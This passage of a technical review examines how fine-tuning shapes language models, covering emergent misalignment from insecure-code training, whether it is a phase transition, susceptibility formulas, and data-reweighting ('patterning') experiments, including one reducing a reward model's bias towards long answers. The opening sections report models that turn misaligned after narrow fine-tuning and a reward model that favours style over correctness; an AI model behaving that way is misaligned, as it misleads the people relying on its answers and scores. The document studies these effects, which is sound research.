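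A weight-space explanation therefore has to account for every route by which a change in the weights affects behaviour, and can't substitute a direction in the activations for a direction in the weights. The Fisher matrix of Springer and colleagues does this in principle, because its gradients pass through the whole network. Blocking updates along its leading eigenvectors would be a fairer test of such an explanation, but Nadaf didn't try it. The closest experiment blocked updates along directions taken from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned. This lowered the tendency towards misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but it also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

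Nadaf also looked for a flat direction that would let misalignment form without raising the original loss. Along every direction tested, the loss rose with the square of the distance, and the persona directions in the weights had about seven times the total curvature of random ones. So none of the tested directions is flat, but the minimum could still be degenerate. In the two-weight network, the loss also rises quadratically from (1, 1) in almost every direction, even though a whole curve of solutions passes through that point.

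Partial blocking may not last. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) restrained selected activation features during fine-tuning, but misalignment eventually returned as training continued. Nadaf's complete removal of the persona directions still worked after a second pass through the data.

### Phase transition or steep curve?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous. Lost refusals and emergent misalignment are both phase transitions in that loose sense, but the two technical senses have stricter requirements.

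A Bayesian phase transition requires two solutions whose free energies cross. None of these studies estimated free energies, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a second solution. If the broad solution fits the data as well as the narrow one and also has a lower λ, there is no phase transition between them.

A bifurcation such as a fold needs a control parameter that varies. In an ordinary fine-tuning run the data stay the same, so the loss surface doesn't change while the weights move across it. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Rao and colleagues, who trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice to see whether its history mattered. When they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, a model trained on bad and then good advice became misaligned again when they returned to bad advice. Before they matched the lengths, the model had stayed aligned,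 which looked like hysteresis, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. A proper test would change the proportion of bad advice in small steps, train to convergence at each one, and then retrace the steps.

A steady change inside the model can look sudden because of how researchers count misaligned answers. Several of these studies count an answer only if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. The share of answers rated below 30 is about 0.003% at the start, 2% halfway through, 16% three quarters of the way through and 50% at the end. A threshold like this could also make behaviour appear to shift after the gradient has peaked, which is the order Arnold and Lörch reported.

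Nadaf's continuous measure, the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, shows no sign of a jump. For each group of prompts, the shift that the first training step would cause in this measure predicted the shift that training actually caused, with a correlation of almost 0.8. The slope of this relation was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375. But most of the shift occurred with both insecure code and its harmless counterpart, and the model gave few misaligned answers in these runs. Schreiber and Goldstein's 671-billion-weight model would be a better place to look for a real discontinuity, because its scores stayed level until step 8 and then dropped steeply.

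## Can the effect of a change in training data be predicted?

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers measured the effect of new data by training models on it. If the change in the data is small enough, a formula from statistical physics can estimate the effect before any training on the new data, using only random variations of the existing weights. Physicists use the formula to calculate a material's susceptibility, the rate at which its magnetisation increases with the strength of a weak magnetic field. For a neural network, the change in the data corresponds to the field.

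### From fluctuations to responses

Suppose a fraction h of the training data comes from a new source. The population loss becomes L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The posterior is then proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]).

Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test. Differentiating its posterior average with respect to h gives two terms. The exponential contributes −nβ times the average of φΔL, and the normalising constant contributes nβ times the average of φ times the average of ΔL. At h = 0 they add up to

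d(average of φ)/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is taken over the original posterior. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide this rate by nβ and call the result the susceptibility, χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). Later papers on language models mostly follow them, so the actual rate of change is nβχ.

Fluctuations around the present solution can predict a response because the new posterior covers the same weights as the old one, with different probabilities. Each probability changes by a factor proportional to exp(−nβhΔL(w)), so weights that do badly on the new source become less likely. For example, suppose the posterior is split equally between two settings of the weights, one with φ = 3 and ΔL = 1 and the other with φ = 1 and ΔL = −1. The average of φ is 2, and its covariance with ΔL is 1. If nβh = 0.1, the formula predicts that the average falls by 0.1 to 1.9,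 and recalculating it with the new probabilities gives 1.900.

The simplest continuous example is a single weight with the loss

L = ½kw² + hw,

where φ and ΔL are both equal to w. At h = 0 the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβk), ignoring the prior. The susceptibility is therefore −1/(nβk), and multiplying by nβ gives a rate of −1/k. The predicted shift, −h/k, is exactly how far the minimum moves, for any h. A weight that fluctuates widely is one that the loss holds loosely, so it also moves further when the data change. As k goes to zero, the response grows without limit.

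### Where linear prediction fails

At a degenerate minimum, the response is limited by terms with higher powers of the weight, so it is no longer proportional to the perturbation h. For example, the loss x⁴/4 + hx has its minimum at −h^(1/3), so h = 0.001 moves the minimum by 0.1, and h = 0.0005 still moves it by 0.079. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the same cube-root law at the critical point of a model with two multiplied factors. It tests for linearity by repeating each measurement with half the perturbation. In the quartic example, this test would reveal the nonlinearity because halving h would raise the measured response per unit of h by 59%.

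The covariance formula still gives a finite answer for x⁴/4, but the answer is accurate only for tiny changes in the data. At nβ = 10,000 the predicted rate is about −68. For h = 0.1 the predicted shift is therefore −6.8, whereas the minimum moves to −0.46.

Near a fold, a linear prediction can even give a solution that no longer exists. The function x³/3 − ax has a local minimum at x = √a. At a = 0.01, this minimum is at x = 0.1 and moves at a rate of 5 per unit of a. The linear formula therefore predicts that lowering a by 0.02 will move it to x = 0, but at a = −0.01 the function has no minimum.

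Prediction fails for a different reason when the change in data switches the posterior between two distant solutions. With nβ = 10,000, a change that raises one solution's loss by 0.001 relative to the other's changes their relative posterior weight by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A sampler that stays close to one solution never samples the other, so its covariances can't be used to predict the switch.

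Whether a response diverges also depends on what one measures. In the two-weight network with weight decay μ and target slope s, each learned weight has size √(s − μ), which changes ever faster, without limit, as μ approaches s from below. The learned slope, s − μ, changes at a constant rate up to that point. The outputs can therefore change smoothly even when the weights are near a critical point. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* makes the same distinction between a coordinate of the weights and a measure of the network's predictions.

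### Susceptibilities in language models

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in a small transformer of the kind Hoogland and colleagues had studied, with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head, φ is the rise in loss when that head's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. The change in the data gives extra weight to one token in one context. A negative susceptibility, after subtracting each head's average, means that variations in the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

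This choice of φ gives little information about where the minimum moves. If a head's loss is ½kw² and the new data add only a linear term, w, the covariance of the two is zero because w and −w are equally likely. If the new data add curvature, ½cw², the average of φ falls by a fraction hc/k for small h. The measurement is therefore closer to a rate of change of the LLC than to a forecast of the new weights.

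They arranged the values in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern separated word endings from word starts. It was nearly the same for every head and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, from all the others. Other methods had already identified the same five heads, and the separation also appeared in networks trained from three other random seeds. A third pattern partly matched heads that help to close brackets.

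The first pattern may partly reflect how the calculation works. Baker and colleagues use the same average of ΔL for every head, taken over samples in which all the network's weights vary. This average depends on the token, so it adds the same pattern to every column. Noise in all the weights can raise the loss most on tokens that the network normally predicts well, such as many word endings, so these tokens would get positive values for every head. The second pattern is better evidence of differences between heads.

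Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They calculated the responses of its attention heads to 780,000 tokens in context, linked tokens with similar responses, and found 510 groups with few links to the rest. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics fell into different groups, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a group when they followed a subject. The responses therefore depend on a token's role as well as its identity.

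In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members. About half of the groups, 259, matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Some groups consist of one token repeated in similar contexts, however, and even very different methods could agree on those. Tokens from the same group still had similar responses in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, although a new search in larger models found only 241 to 358 groups.

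These studies show that the responses have a meaningful structure, but they don't test the formula's predictions. Testing them requires changing the data, retraining the network, and measuring the result.

### Choosing data to produce a change

If susceptibilities give the effect of a change in the data, one can also work backwards from a desired effect to the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example. Leaving out factors of nβ, a small change dh in the examples' weights changes the measured quantities by

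dμ = χ dh.

There are usually far more examples than quantities, so many choices of dh give the same dμ. Patterning takes the smallest, dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. For instance, if one quantity has susceptibilities of 3 and 1 to two examples, the smallest change that raises it by 1 adds 0.3 to the first example's weight and 0.1 to the second's.

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the second pattern from the small transformer to find tokens associated with the induction circuit. They then trained new networks with those tokens' losses multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher multipliers made them form earlier. Networks trained normally typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

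These results agree with the prediction, but a simpler rule for choosing the tokens might have worked as well. The tokens mostly continue repeated sequences, so removing them from the loss removes most of the training signal for continuing them. Comparing these results with those for tokens chosen by searching the text for repetitions would show how much the susceptibilities add.

In the second, more demanding experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could reach perfect accuracy either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing the network on the missing strings shows which rule it learned.

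Both rules have zero loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They added similar strings to the data and trained 100 new networks on each version:

| Training data | Strings meant to raise λ for | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
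|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Nesting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Counting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the networks count, and one near 1 means they check the nesting. Accuracy moved in the intended direction in both cases, and with the "almost nested" strings all 100 networks learned to count. The estimated λ changed as planned only with those strings, rising for networks that check nesting and hardly changing for those that count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ for networks that count, but λ fell for both kinds of network, and fell further for those that check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

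There is also an explanation that doesn't involve λ. An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, so it is easier to reject by counting brackets than by checking their nesting. An "almost equal" string has nearly the right total, but for much of its length more brackets have been closed than opened, so it is easier to reject by checking the nesting. Each kind gives a network practice at the rule that rejects it more easily. The susceptibilities did pick out useful examples, but the experiment doesn't show that they worked by changing λ.

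### A test on reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs.

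They used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style (Easy), the same style (Normal) or the plainer style (Hard). Their first target was to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. A second target set separate goals for fifteen losses, one for each level of difficulty in each of five subjects. After calculating the weights, they trained the model again with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with RewardBench 2 as a separate benchmark:

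| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. The model relied less on style, as intended, but didn't get better at judging answers overall. The fifteen-loss target improved the overall score but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more than the three-loss target did.

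For comparison, SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, improved Hard accuracy by at most 10.3 points, or 13.2 when the features were chosen using examples from RM-Bench. The 13.2 figure is the fairer comparison because patterning also used RM-Bench, though both figures come from other reward models. Patterning did more than penalise length. When Wang and colleagues tried weights based only on answer length, the weights overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and did much more damage on RewardBench 2 than patterning did.

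The reweighting had one severe side effect, a fall in Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they set those weights back to 1 and trained again, Easy accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard remained. This is strong evidence about the cause, because they changed the weights of the suspected pairs and measured the effect.

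The experiment supports the direction of the predicted change much more than its size. Taken literally, the linear formula predicted that the Easy loss would rise by about 2 and the Hard loss would fall by about 2, but a reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69. About 5% of the calculated weights were negative, and for these Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also chose the target and strength of the reweighting by comparing several options on both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They acknowledge that they found the direction useful at this strength empirically and that the theory doesn't guarantee it.

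### Physical data and response peaks

Data from a physical system often have a natural control parameter. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty squares. Every grid had a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top, and the control parameter h set how densely the grids were filled. Most squares don't affect whether a path exists, so the researchers looked at what was contributed to the susceptibility by the squares that had to be filled to complete a path.

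This contribution was largest at low h, which suggested that the network would learn about paths more effectively from sparser grids. New networks trained on data weighted towards low h did learn to generate connected paths faster than those trained on data weighted towards high h. The loss and the length of its gradient were less clear indicators of this result. The dot product of the gradient of the loss at a given h and the gradient of the loss on the necessary squares showed a somewhat similar pattern, and it needs no posterior sampling.

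In a second experiment, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to data with stronger collisions changed from positive to negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so detecting the change required knowing which part to measure.

The grids themselves also have a phase transition. In an infinite grid that isn't required to contain a path, a path first appears at a density of about 0.593. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing special near this density, probably because their grids were small and they hadn't designed the experiment to look for the transition. In any case, a phase transition in the data need not cause one in the network's posterior.

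In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) looked for response peaks near changes in the posterior. Plummer held the data fixed and varied the inverse temperature β in a mixture of two Gaussians, a regression with a low-rank matrix, and a network with ten hidden neurons. In each case the susceptibility, defined as β times the variance of the measured quantity, peaked where the posterior was changing its structure, for example where redundant neurons stopped contributing.

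But a peak can occur without any such change. Take one weight with a standard normal prior and a log-likelihood of −½kw². Its posterior variance is 1/(1 + βk), so β times the variance of w² is

2β/(1 + βk)²,

which peaks at β = 1/k. The model has a single solution throughout, and the peak only marks where the data begin to outweigh the prior. Plummer describes the experiments as illustrative. To use such peaks as evidence of a transition, one would also have to show that they sharpen as the amount of data grows, or that the posterior splits between distinct solutions.

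### Can one checkpoint predict a new training run?

The sampler stays near the trained weights because of the localisation term of strength γ, and this limits how large a response it can detect. In the quadratic example, the term changes the calculated rate from −1/k to

−nβ/(nβk + γ).

Baker and colleagues used the same settings as the Pythia compression study (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), which halve the calculated rate in a direction with curvature 10. With curvature 0.01, the calculated rate is about −0.1 instead of −100. The calculation therefore leaves out most of the response in the directions where a change in the data would move the weights furthest. It may still rank training examples usefully if directions with higher curvature determine the behaviour of interest.

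Prediction is also harder when the network is retrained from new random weights. The covariances describe the region around one solution, but Kwok and colleagues found that changing even a single starting weight can lead to a different one. The patterning experiments still worked on newly trained networks. One likely reason is that the susceptibilities capture relations between training examples that hold for many solutions, such as which examples reward length.

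The reward models provide some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues used the data weights they calculated on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to train other models. With the three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter one. These models have different parameter spaces, so the local geometry of the first model can't carry over directly. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the data weights also saves computation, since calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

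So far, local sampling has been useful for choosing which examples to emphasise, but it hasn't reliably predicted how large the effect will be, and it can't find a better solution outside the region it samples. A direct test would apply the same reweighting at full, half and quarter strength. At each strength, researchers would continue training from the original checkpoint and train several networks from scratch, then compare the measured changes with the predicted ones. If the predictions held only for continued training, the local calculation would be sound, but the path of training would matter too much for it to predict the result of a new run. If the predictions failed even for continued training, and halving the reweighting didn't halve the effect, the change in the data would be too large for linear response.
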